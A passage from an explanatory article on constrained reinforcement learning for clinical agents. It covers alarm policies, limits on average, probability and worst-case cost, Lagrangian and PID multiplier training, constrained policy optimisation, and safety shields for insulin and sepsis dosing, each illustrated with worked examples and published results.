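The mixture of B and C meets the limit on average, but a third of the patients get B, which misses four times as many events as C. Clinical trials also assign patients at random, but they do so with consent and because nobody knows which treatment is better, whereas here the designer already knows that B misses more events.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes randomised treatment as "often neither legally permissible nor ethically acceptable". A hospital investigating a missed event would also have to explain that a random number had assigned the patient to the less sensitive policy.

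The alternative is a deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action for the same information. In the example, this adds 50 false alarms if D is available and 150 if C is the only choice. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) found that the restriction made a negligible difference in most of its test problems, although a significant number of policies for problems with no fixed end became substantially worse. The best deterministic policy is also much harder to compute. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that the task is NP-hard for most common constraints, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, but proves that efficient methods can get close to the best policy.

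If the agent can tell which patients are at higher risk, it could use C for them and B for the others, so that the choice depends on need instead of chance.

Even a deterministic policy can meet a limit on the average miss rate while having a much higher miss rate in one group of patients. Suppose that 90 of the 100 deteriorations occur in patients who keep their sensors on and 10 in confused patients who pull them off. The policy could meet the limit of 2 misses per 100 by catching every event in the first group and missing 2 of the 10 in the second, which is a miss rate of 20% for the confused patients. To prevent this, clinicians have to set a separate limit for each group they want to protect.

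### Four kinds of limit

An average is only one of the quantities that a constraint can limit. Take the earlier group of 100 patients in which only four ever have glucose below 54 mg/dL, and let those four spend 350 minutes a day there. Let $C$ be a patient's daily minutes below 54. The four kinds of limit judge this group very differently:

| What the constraint limits | Formula | Result for the 100 patients | Clinical limits it suits |
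|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ | 14 minutes, within the 14.4 allowed | Alarm workload, number of blood tests |
| Probability of a violation | $\Pr(C>d)\le\delta$ | 4% exceed 30 minutes, too many if the limit is 1% | How often a dangerous episode may occur |
| Average of the worst cases | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)\le d$ | 140 minutes for the worst tenth | Harm that grows with its duration or amount |
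| Every step | $\Pr(c_t\le d \text{ for all } t)=1$ | Broken at the first reading below 54, if none may occur | Dose caps, compulsory alarms |

An average suits alarm workload because fewer alarms for one patient can offset a few extra for another. Time with very low glucose does not balance out across patients.

A limit on probability matches requests such as "no more than one patient-week in 100 with a low lasting over half an hour". Wachi and colleagues say that such limits are difficult to solve directly. Researchers often limit the expected number of violations instead, which works because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number:

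$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}]$$

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests its method on robots, uses this approach and notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It can be much stricter than the clinicians asked for. If each long low spans seven five-minute readings and the agent counts every reading, an expected total of 0.01 allows a long low in one patient-week in 700, rather than one in 100.

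If the designer counts only the first violation in each patient-week, the expected count equals the probability of at least one violation. But then a patient who has already had one long low gets no further protection from the constraint for the rest of that week, because a second one adds nothing to the count.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, keeps counting. It is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

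$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of patients do not exceed. With 100 patients and $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula adds up the ten highest costs and divides by ten, which gives (4 × 350 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 140 minutes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a shorter definition, the average of all costs at or above the 90th percentile. That definition fails for these patients because their 90th percentile is zero, so it would average all 100 costs and give 14 minutes.

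A limit on CVaR also limits the probability of exceeding the same value. If the worst tenth of patients average no more than 30 minutes, at most a tenth of all patients can exceed 30 minutes. Otherwise everyone in the worst tenth would exceed 30 minutes, and so would their average.

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that agents trained to meet a safety limit on average often do badly in their worst episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard methods on navigation tasks that limited the average safety cost per episode to 25. In the worst tenth of episodes, the safety cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the agents also exceeded the limit on average, but one averaged only 19 across all episodes and 139 in its worst tenth.

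On one of the tasks, Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes. The agents almost stopped earning reward while their worst episodes were still far over the limit. In simulated running and walking, several methods controlled the worst episodes and still performed well. Tetteh and Fleming link the difference to whether the agent can often complete an episode both safely and successfully, though they did not establish the cause. An insulin agent could have the same problem, since it can avoid nearly all episodes of low blood sugar by giving almost no insulin.

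A limit on every step is the strictest of the four, and Wachi and colleagues note that limits that must hold with certainty usually lower the reward. A related version limits each patient's total, which fits NICE's limit of four fluid doses in sepsis. To follow it, the agent must know how much fluid the patient has already had, because the same blood pressure may call for another dose after two doses but not after four. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* that policies based only on the current state cannot always solve such problems. They therefore add the remaining allowance to the state.

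Their method also shows why certainty is the wrong standard for most outcomes. It classes an action as safe only if the worst state that could follow is safe, however improbable that state is. Since a patient could skip dinner after taking insulin, almost any dose could lead to low blood sugar, and the method would rule it out.

### The price hidden in a limit

Zhao objects to enforcing a hard exclusion with a large negative reward because the agent can accept the penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere. That is how the retrained AI Clinician could keep recommending hazardous doses. A larger penalty might have stopped it. If survival and death are 200 points apart, no gain in survival can make up for a penalty above 200, so the best policy would avoid hazardous doses as long as a safer dose was available. But training may not find the best policy, and forbidding the dose is simpler and more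 reliable when software can check each action before anyone carries it out.

No penalty, however large, can rule out missed events, because the agent does not fully control whether it misses one. In the example, any weight above 150 leads to policy C, which still misses 1 event in 100. Clinicians also cannot tell from the weight alone what miss rate to expect.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that constraints also improve accountability. Anyone can check a limit of 2 misses per 100, and raising it to 3 is a visible change. Lowering the penalty weight on a miss from 160 to 140 relaxes safety much more, but it can look like routine tuning. Weights can also be hard to set. In a small classification task with a target of 70%, none of 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude hit the target, while a method that adjusted the weight during training hit it with 15 of 20 settings. Ramirez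 and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed weight.

Setting a constraint still requires a value judgement. With policies A, B and C, tightening the limit from 4 misses to 2 adds 300 false alarms, or 150 for each miss avoided. Clinicians who choose 2 have therefore implicitly decided that avoiding a miss is worth at least 150 false alarms. Tightening the limit from 8 to 4 adds only 25 for each miss avoided. The designer should show clinicians these figures before they approve a limit, because some would probably choose a different one.

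The cutoff can also be sharper than the medical evidence supports. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often better when a quantity has no clear threshold or is only a preference. Sepsis hazards are borderline. Giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure is usually wrong, but an absolute ban would deny it to the occasional patient who needs it. A hospital could forbid the agent from choosing that dose by itself and let a clinician approve exceptions.

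A limit on missed events also gives the agent no incentive to miss fewer than the limit allows. Suppose the limit allows 2 missed events, and the agent could catch one of them by raising ten more false alarms. A reward that penalises only false alarms will discourage it from doing so. Designers can fix this by keeping a moderate penalty for missed events in the reward alongside the limit.

### Limits that no policy can meet

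Suppose the clinicians ask for at most 2 missed events, and the nurses for at most 300 false alarms. Policy C meets the first limit and A meets the second, but no mixture of A, B and C meets both. Keeping misses to 2 results in at least 450 false alarms, and keeping false alarms to 300 results in at least 3 misses. People must decide which limit to relax, because the calculation only shows that the two conflict.

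*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes a simple test of whether any policy can meet a single limit. The designer ignores the original reward and looks for the policy with the lowest safety cost. If even that policy exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it. With several limits, passing this test for each one separately does not guarantee that one policy can meet them all, as the example shows. The test is less certain with a neural network, because a failure may mean only that training did not find a good enough policy.

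Rules that work well for most patients can still conflict for one. Festor and colleagues count withholding fluid as hazardous when blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low, and they suggest adding fluid boluses in heart failure to the list of hazards. If a designer wrote the heart failure rule as a ban on all fluid, the agent would have no permitted action for a patient with all three conditions. Before training, the designer should search old records for patients in whom the rules conflict and ask clinicians which rule takes priority.

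In other cases the limit is reasonable, but the agent starts too late to keep the patient within it. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that from some states every policy eventually violates the constraint. Yang (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommends identifying the states from which a policy can still satisfy the constraints before using it. A patient whose glucose is 56 mg/dL and falling fast after a large insulin dose is probably not in such a state, because stopping the insulin now would not take effect quickly enough. A rule against going below 54 mg/dL then gives the agent no guidance, since every action breaks it. The designer needs a second rule that the agent can always follow, such as stopping insulin and calling a nurse at once.

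## Training an agent to meet constraints

Once clinicians have set a limit that some policy can meet, the agent has to learn such a policy. The most common approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit back into a penalty but adjusts the penalty's weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, during training. The weight rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while the agent stays within it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right value.

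### A penalty that adjusts itself

Training repeats the same loop thousands of times. The agent runs a batch of episodes, nearly always in a simulator, and the training program averages the return and the safety cost over the batch. The program then adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + K(\hat J_C - d)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the average safety cost in the batch, $d$ is the limit and $K$ is a step size. Finally, the program updates the policy to increase the return minus $\lambda$ times the safety cost, then repeats the loop.

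Take alarm policies B (4 misses and 150 false alarms per 100 deteriorations) and C (1 miss and 600 false alarms) from the earlier example, with its limit of 2 misses. B scores better while the multiplier is below 150, and C when it is above. Suppose the multiplier has climbed to 145, the step size is 10, and the agent always has time to learn the better policy before the next update:

1. At 145 the agent learns B and misses 4, which is 2 over the limit. The multiplier rises to 145 + 10 × 2 = 165.
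2. At 165 it learns C and misses 1, which is 1 under the limit. The multiplier falls to 155.
3. At 155 it keeps C and again misses 1. The multiplier falls to 145, where it started.

The cycle then repeats for as long as training continues. Over the three rounds the agent averages 2 misses and 450 false alarms, which is the mixture of B and C that meets the limit with the fewest false alarms. But the hospital gets only the policy that the agent has when training stops. If training stops after a round with B, that policy misses twice as many events as the limit allows, even though the average over training meets the limit. The designer therefore has to test the saved policy itself.

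A large multiplier can also destabilise training by making policy updates very large. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) divides the whole objective by $1+\lambda$ to prevent this. At a multiplier of 150, the reward has a weight of 1/151 and the safety cost 150/151. The paper also uses separate critic networks to predict the return and the safety cost, because a single critic trained on the combined score would be out of date whenever the multiplier changed.

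### Why the cost overshoots

A neural network can't switch from B to C in one round. Its policy changes gradually, so the multiplier keeps responding to a problem that the agent has already begun to correct.

In this example, misses fall by 1 per round for every 20 points the multiplier is above 150 and rise by 1 for every 20 points it is below. The step size is 20, and the agent starts with 4 misses and a multiplier of 150. The last two columns show the same agent with an extra term in the multiplier.

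| Round | Misses | Multiplier | Misses, with extra term | Multiplier, with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 190 | 4 | 230 |
| 2 | 2 | 190 | 0 | 110 |
| 3 | 0 | 150 | 2 | 150 |
| 4 | 0 | 110 | 2 | 150 |
| 5 | 2 | 110 | 2 | 150 |
| 6 | 4 | 150 | 2 | 150 |
| 7 | 4 | 190 | 2 | 150 |

Without the extra term, the agent meets the limit exactly in round 2, but the multiplier is still 190, so misses fall to zero and false alarms presumably rise sharply. The multiplier falls only after the agent has become too cautious. By round 5 it is so low that misses exceed the limit again, and round 7 is the same as round 1.

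Stooke and colleagues explain the swings by comparing the method to a thermostat-like controller. The ordinary multiplier is a running total of all past excesses, which engineers call integral control, so it is slow to reverse. Proofs that the method converges usually assume that the multiplier changes even more slowly than the policy. The penalty can then take full effect only after many rounds of violations, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not with patients.

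### Damping the swings with PID control

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which is widely used in industry, adds two terms to the running total:

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\bigr)$$

$\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running total of excesses, and $\partial$ is the rise in safety cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The three $K$ values, called gains, set the strength of each term.

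The last two columns of the table use $K_P = K_I = 20$ and no derivative term. In round 1 the agent is 2 misses over the limit, so the proportional term immediately adds 40 to the multiplier. In round 2 it is 2 under, so the same term subtracts 40. Misses overshoot once and then stay at 2. These gains suit the example unusually well, though. If $K_P$ were above 30, the swings would grow instead of shrinking.

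The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if the agent is still under the limit. If the limit were 2 misses and misses rose from 0.5 to 1.5 in one round, a derivative gain of 20 would add 20 to the multiplier.

Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to reach targets without touching hazards. The ordinary method overshot or oscillated in most tasks. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and the robots still earned high rewards over a wide range of integral gains. A very large integral gain alone also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier jumped between extremes from round to round and the robots earned less reward. In one task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

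The disadvantage is that the designer now has three gains to tune. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks, warns that too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate and too large a derivative gain makes it react to noise. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that PID control often does no better in practice than the ordinary update.

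### Limiting each policy change

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep the agent within the limit at every update, not only at the end of training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose each new policy $\pi$ by solving a small problem based on the current policy $\pi_k$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[A(s,a)\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr]\le d, \qquad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

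$A(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the current policy's average return from that state. $A_C(s,a)$ is the same difference for safety cost. The first condition keeps the new policy's predicted cost within the limit. If the current policy misses 1.8 events per 100 and the limit is 2, the update may add at most 0.2 predicted misses per 100 events. The second condition limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones, because the prediction uses states that the old policy visited and a very different policy would visit other states.

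CPO also has multipliers, but it computes them from scratch at each update instead of accumulating them over earlier rounds. If no small change to the policy can bring the predicted cost within the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost fastest.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can break the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

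$\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in future safety cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. The bound is too loose to assure a hospital that the policy will meet its limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and an $\epsilon$ of only 0.01, the second term is 14. If the limit were 2, the bound would guarantee only that the safety cost stays below 16.

Even this bound applies only to an exact solution. With a neural network, CPO uses a linear approximation of the cost and estimates everything from a finite batch of episodes. It then shrinks the step until the estimates satisfy the conditions, but the estimates may be wrong. To leave a margin for error, Achiam and colleagues add the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the safety cost.

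In tests on simulated robots, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overcorrected or undercorrected. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot safe but greatly reduced its reward. A fixed penalty was even worse. In one task, a weight of 1 led to huge safety costs, and with a weight of 5, the robot never earned any reward.

### Which methods do best

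CPO led early on, but Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better. Stooke and colleagues' own PID version then beat those results. The leading methods of 2026 mostly keep the Lagrangian loop, with changes meant to make the penalty respond faster.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a second penalty that applies only while the agent is over the safety limit. The penalty is larger where the safety cost responds weakly to policy changes and smaller where a large correction would overshoot. On navigation and walking tasks, agents trained with this method returned to safety faster and earned more reward within the limit than those trained with earlier Lagrangian and fixed-penalty methods.

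Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, estimate how much the safety cost drifts during training for reasons other than the multiplier, and cancel that drift. They also tighten the limit gradually, starting from the untrained agent's cost. Compared with ordinary and PID multipliers, their method cut the rate of violations by up to 74% and the average safety cost by up to 67%. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the usual update with one that avoids abrupt jumps in the multiplier. Their agents met the limit on average cost in all six test settings.

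These results don't establish which method is best, because each comes from the developers of the method that did best, and none of the comparisons involves patients. Tetteh and Fleming's tests also show that an agent can meet an average limit and still do very badly in its worst episodes. For a ward agent, a PID multiplier is a reasonable starting point because it takes only a few extra lines of code, but the designer should check that it beats the ordinary update on the ward's own simulator.

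### Guideline violations in sepsis

*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) applies a Lagrangian penalty to sepsis treatment. The agents choose among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. They learn from intensive care records by implicit Q-learning, an offline method that estimates the value only of actions clinicians took.

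The safety cost was 1 whenever a dose broke a rule based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, for instance a high vasopressor dose before the patient had received enough fluid. The limit was an average cost of 0.10, or one violation in ten decisions. One pair of agents used only structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results. The other pair also used clinical notes and the pattern of what staff had measured and when.

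| Policy | Guideline violations | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Structured data, no constraint | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Structured data, constraint | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Richer representation, no constraint | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Richer representation, constraint | 5.3% | 0.662 |

Without a constraint, both agents broke the guidelines far more often than the clinicians they had learned from. The constraint cut each agent's violations by more than half. Festor and colleagues' fixed penalty had lowered hazardous recommendations by only 6%, though the hazards in that study were different and harder for the agent to detect.

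The constraint appears to lower survival by about one percentage point, since the reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death and the estimated value fell from 0.679 to 0.662. But the estimates are probably not accurate enough to measure a difference that small. About 13% of the patients died, and training used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If the evaluation used the same discount, the clinicians' true average return must have been at least 0.60, but it was estimated at 0.528. That error of about 0.07 would be four times the apparent effect of the constraint.

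It is also odd that violations ended at 5.3%, well below the 10% limit. The multiplier should have fallen, letting the agent break more rules whenever that raised its expected reward, until violations approached the limit. Perhaps the multiplier was still falling when training ended, or the penalty was stronger than the limit required. The agents also never treated anyone, so the violation rates describe their choices for patients whose condition reflected the clinicians' earlier treatment. An agent that treated patients from the start would soon face different situations.

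### Missed referrals in general practice

In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested constrained training on a harder task. They built 2,428 simulated consultations from records of real visits to general practitioners. A language model plays the patient, and the agent can ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. Senior physicians confirmed which patients needed referral.

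Chen and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model. One used a single reward that combined correct diagnosis and treatment with a penalty for safety failures. The other kept the safety cost separate and weighted it with a Lagrange multiplier. The test set had 201 patients who needed referral and 284 who didn't.

| | Before training | Single combined reward | Constrained training |
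|---|---|---|---|
| Needed referrals missed | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Needless referrals | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |

Constrained training did better than the combined reward on both safety measures, but with only about three fewer missed referrals and seven fewer needless ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The constrained model still missed more than four in five of the patients who needed a specialist, and it made more needless referrals than the untrained model.

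The trained agent also referred the wrong patients. It referred at most 18% of those who needed a specialist and 26% of those who didn't, so referring a random quarter of all patients would have caught more of the serious cases with slightly fewer needless referrals. Training mainly made the agent refer more often and only slightly improved its choice of patients.

The definition of the safety cost helps explain this. Chen and colleagues describe missed referrals as the more serious error, but the safety cost is 1 for any wrong final decision, whether a missed referral or a needless one. An agent that makes one fewer needless referral but misses one more cancer therefore has the same safety cost. A separate cost and limit for missed referrals would have matched the clinical priority better.

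The limit was also zero, which this agent could not meet. As long as the agent made any mistakes, the multiplier could only rise, so Chen and colleagues capped it at 6 to keep training stable. Once the multiplier reached the cap, it acted as a fixed penalty. The experiment therefore mostly compares two kinds of penalty, rather than a penalty with an enforced limit. Chen and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety.

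### Signs of trouble during training

A multiplier that keeps rising often means that no policy can meet the limit. The theory behind these methods usually assumes that some policy can stay strictly below the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) call this assumption Slater's condition in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. A limit of zero mistakes can never satisfy it, because no agent can make fewer than zero mistakes.

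The multiplier can also rise too far when the limit is achievable but the agent starts a long way from it. If an agent spends 50 rounds at 6 misses over the limit with a step size of 20, the multiplier climbs by 6,000. If the agent then stays 1 miss under the limit, the multiplier takes 300 rounds to come back down, during which the agent raises far too many alarms. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) prevents this build-up by replacing the running total with a weighted average that gives old excesses less and less weight. However, when the agent is exactly on the limit, the average and the penalty both fade to zero, so the agent tends to settle slightly over the limit.

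Capping the multiplier flattens its curve, which looks like successful training even though the safety cost remains above the limit. Anyone reporting a constrained agent should therefore give the final multiplier, any cap on it, and the measured safety cost next to the limit.

Estimates of the safety cost are unreliable when deteriorations are rare. Suppose each batch contains 50 deteriorations and the agent's true miss rate is 4%, twice the limit of 2%. The agent has a 40% chance of missing at most one deterioration in a given batch, in which case it appears to meet the limit and the multiplier doesn't rise. With 1,000 deteriorations per batch, the chance of this error is below one in a thousand. A simulator can produce more deteriorations than a ward would, as long as the program corrects for this when it counts false alarms. Averaging over several batches also helps, but it delays the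 multiplier's response and can bring back the oscillation.

The multiplier depends only on the average that the designer chooses, so it falls once that average is inside the limit, even if a small group of patients is still far outside it. If clinicians have set a separate limit for a group, that group therefore needs its own safety cost and multiplier. Ni and Kamgarpour describe a stricter approach for agents that must work across many tasks, which here could be types of patient. At each step, training improves the policy for the task that breaks its limit by the most. This works only if one policy can meet the limit for every type of patient. Even then, real patients may differ from all the simulated ones.

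## Checking each action before it is carried out

An agent can meet every limit in training and still choose a dangerous dose for a patient unlike the ones it learned from. Designers often add a shield, software that checks each action just before it takes effect and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The simplest shields need only a list of rules, while others rely on a forecast of how the patient will respond and can misjudge an action if that forecast is wrong.

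### Taking forbidden actions off the menu

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. It suits limits that software can check from what it already knows, such as NICE's maximum of four 250 ml fluid doses in sepsis. After the fourth dose, the mask removes the option to give fluid. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

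$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

where $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the policy gives 60% to fluid, 30% to a vasopressor and 10% to waiting. With fluid removed, the other two rise to 75% and 25%.

A deep Q-network with a mask takes the allowed action with the highest estimated value. During training, the mask also has to apply when choosing the best action in the next state. Otherwise the network will overvalue states in which the best action is forbidden.

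### Rules that demand an alarm or block a dose

A fixed rule can also force an action when the patient's readings require it. Haque and colleagues used overrides of this kind, which caught nearly all the emergencies their network had missed.

On the night when the ward patient's heart and breathing rates rise, the partial NEWS2 score reaches 6. Suppose the agent values waiting at −2.1 and an urgent alarm at −2.4, so it would wait. A rule requiring at least an urgent alarm for scores of 5 or more rules out waiting and every lesser alarm, so the agent raises the urgent alarm. A second rule triggers a measurement of the missing blood pressure. The cuff reading brings the score to 8, and only the emergency alarm is still allowed.

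The rule sets a minimum, so the agent can still raise an alarm earlier or at a higher level. After the first emergency alarm, the rule should not force another unless the 30-minute deadline passes without an assessment.

Such a rule guarantees an alarm whenever the score is high, but it can miss patients who deteriorate without a high score. The periodic score in Peelen and colleagues' study missed nearly half of the escalations, so the agent would have to detect those without the rule.

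For insulin, Lops, Ramdan and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, used a guard with these rules:

- Below 90 mg/dL, stop insulin.
- From 90 to 110, give at most 0.02 units a minute.
- Above 110, give at most 2 units a minute.
- Change the rate by at most 0.03 units a minute at each three-minute step.
- After any reading below 70, give at most 0.10 units a minute for the next half hour.

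The rules can conflict because the limit on changes, as written, covers decreases as well as increases. If that limit took priority over the first rule, an insulin rate of 0.6 units a minute would take an hour to reach zero. Stopping insulin should therefore always take priority.

With this guard in place, ten simulated adults treated by the reinforcement learning agent still spent 5.3% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, over the consensus limit of 4%. One spent 20.7% of the time below that level. The guard responds to the current reading, but insulin from earlier doses keeps working after the pump stops.

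### Correcting a dose instead of refusing it

A shield that finds an unsafe action can replace it with a fixed safe one or with the nearest safe one. Krasowski and colleagues call the second method action projection:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a,\hat a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1$$

If the maximum dose is 3 units and the agent proposes 4, projection reduces it to 3. Projection works well for doses because they have a natural order. It works less well for choosing among different kinds of actions, because nobody can say whether waiting is closer to ordering a blood test or to calling a nurse.

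Projection keeps as much of the agent's decision as possible, but this doesn't always give the best performance. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a simulated pendulum and a small drone, all the methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average.

### One insulin dose and two shields

Suppose a patient's glucose is 150 mg/dL and falling slowly, with 3 units of insulin still active from an earlier dose. The agent proposes 2 more units.

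Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a rule shield modelled on the safety features of commercial pumps. If glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and makes the patient eat about 15 g of carbohydrate. If glucose is below 100 and falling, the shield blocks any extra dose. If glucose is above 250, the shield forces a correction dose unless 2 or more units are still active. At 150, none of these rules applies, so the patient gets the 2 units.

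A predictive shield forecasts the effect of each dose. Suppose it forecasts the lowest glucose over the next two hours as 62 with the proposed 2 units, 74 with 1 unit and 86 with none. If it rejects any dose with a forecast below 80, it rejects both 2 units and 1 unit. A shield that corrects doses could halve the dose again to 0.5 units, which just passes with a forecast of 80.

In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) search for the largest acceptable dose in this way and give nothing if no dose passes. Their shield leaves a margin based on the forecaster's past errors. In simulation, six virtual adults spent 83.75% of the time in range, but 8.83% of the time below 70, more than twice the consensus limit. With two conventional controllers, the time below 70 was 22% and 23%. Liu and colleagues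 did not run their agent without its shield, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shield contributed.

Two of their design choices may explain some of the remaining lows. The forecast covers only 30 minutes, and much of a dose's effect comes later. The shield also skips the forecast when glucose is high and rising, which is when the agent is likely to propose its largest doses, though fixed caps still apply. For comparison, MiniMed's *About SmartGuard mode* describes a commercial pump whose Safe Meal Bolus feature looks four hours ahead and slightly reduces a meal dose that might cause a low.

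If the model is small enough, a designer can compute the risks in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state before training, then blocks actions above a threshold such as 1% or 0.1%. This works in simple games, but a patient has far too many possible states to list. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes risks only for the near future, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

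### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a limit on the patient's condition into a limit on how fast the patient may approach it. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. For a glucose limit of 70 mg/dL, the simplest choice is $h = G - 70$. The shield then allows only actions for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

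where $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$. In words, the closer the patient is to the limit, the more slowly they may approach it, and at the limit they may not move any closer. With $\alpha(h) = 0.02h$ per minute, glucose may fall by up to 1 mg/dL a minute at 120, by 0.2 at 80 and not at all at 70. If the inequality holds at every moment, glucose never crosses 70.

For insulin, this simple version fails because of the delay. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses three equations for glucose $G$, the delayed effect of insulin $X$, and insulin in the blood $I$:

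$$\dot G = -p_1(G-G_b) - GX + D \qquad \dot X = -p_2X + p_3(I-I_b) \qquad \dot I = -n(I-I_b) + a$$

$D$ is glucose from food, $G_b$ and $I_b$ are fasting levels, and the other letters except $a$ are constants. The dose $a$ appears only in the third equation. It has no immediate effect on how fast glucose is falling, so the agent's choice of dose doesn't change whether the inequality holds now. A dose that will cause severely low glucose in an hour passes the check now. By the time the inequality fails, it may be too late to prevent the low by withholding insulin.

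The designer therefore has to work back through the equations and limit insulin in the blood early enough to keep its delayed effect, and in turn glucose, within bounds. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) uses a layered design like this for an insulin pump. Under certain conditions, it gives formal bounds on glucose for every patient whose characteristics fall within a stated range. One difficulty is that the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

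Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees require a model that covers everything the real system might do, and that these methods do not apply without one. No one has such a model for a patient with sepsis. Barrier functions are also a poor fit for alarms, because an alarm affects the patient only through what the staff decide to do.

### Eight trained agents on new patients

Kwon and colleagues tested whether agents that meet their limits in training stay safe with new patients. Their simulator covers type 1 diabetes and two forms of type 2, with and without a pump, in virtual children, adolescents and adults. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither, while background insulin stays fixed.

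The researchers trained agents with eight constrained algorithms, each on a single virtual patient per age group and diabetes type. They then tested each agent for seven simulated days on the nine other patients in its group. Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients' blood glucose in range for 83% to 89% of the time. On the new patients, the figure fell to between 74% and 78%, and all seven missed the safety targets of at least 80% time in range and a risk index below 5. The eighth algorithm had already failed in training.

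Training on one patient is an extreme case, and training on a wider range of patients would probably narrow the gap. But a hospital could face the same problem whenever its patients differ from those in the simulator.

Kwon and colleagues then added the shields without retraining the agents. The table gives their results in new patients with type 1 diabetes for two of the algorithms: constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lag, a policy-gradient method with a Lagrange multiplier.

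| | No shield | Rule shield | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO: time in range | 81.73% | 82.73% | 86.92% |
| CPO: low-glucose events | 12.43% | 1.83% | 5.52% |
| CPO: high-glucose events | 0.34% | 7.11% | 0.17% |
| CPO: risk index | 4.82 | 6.00 | 3.23 |
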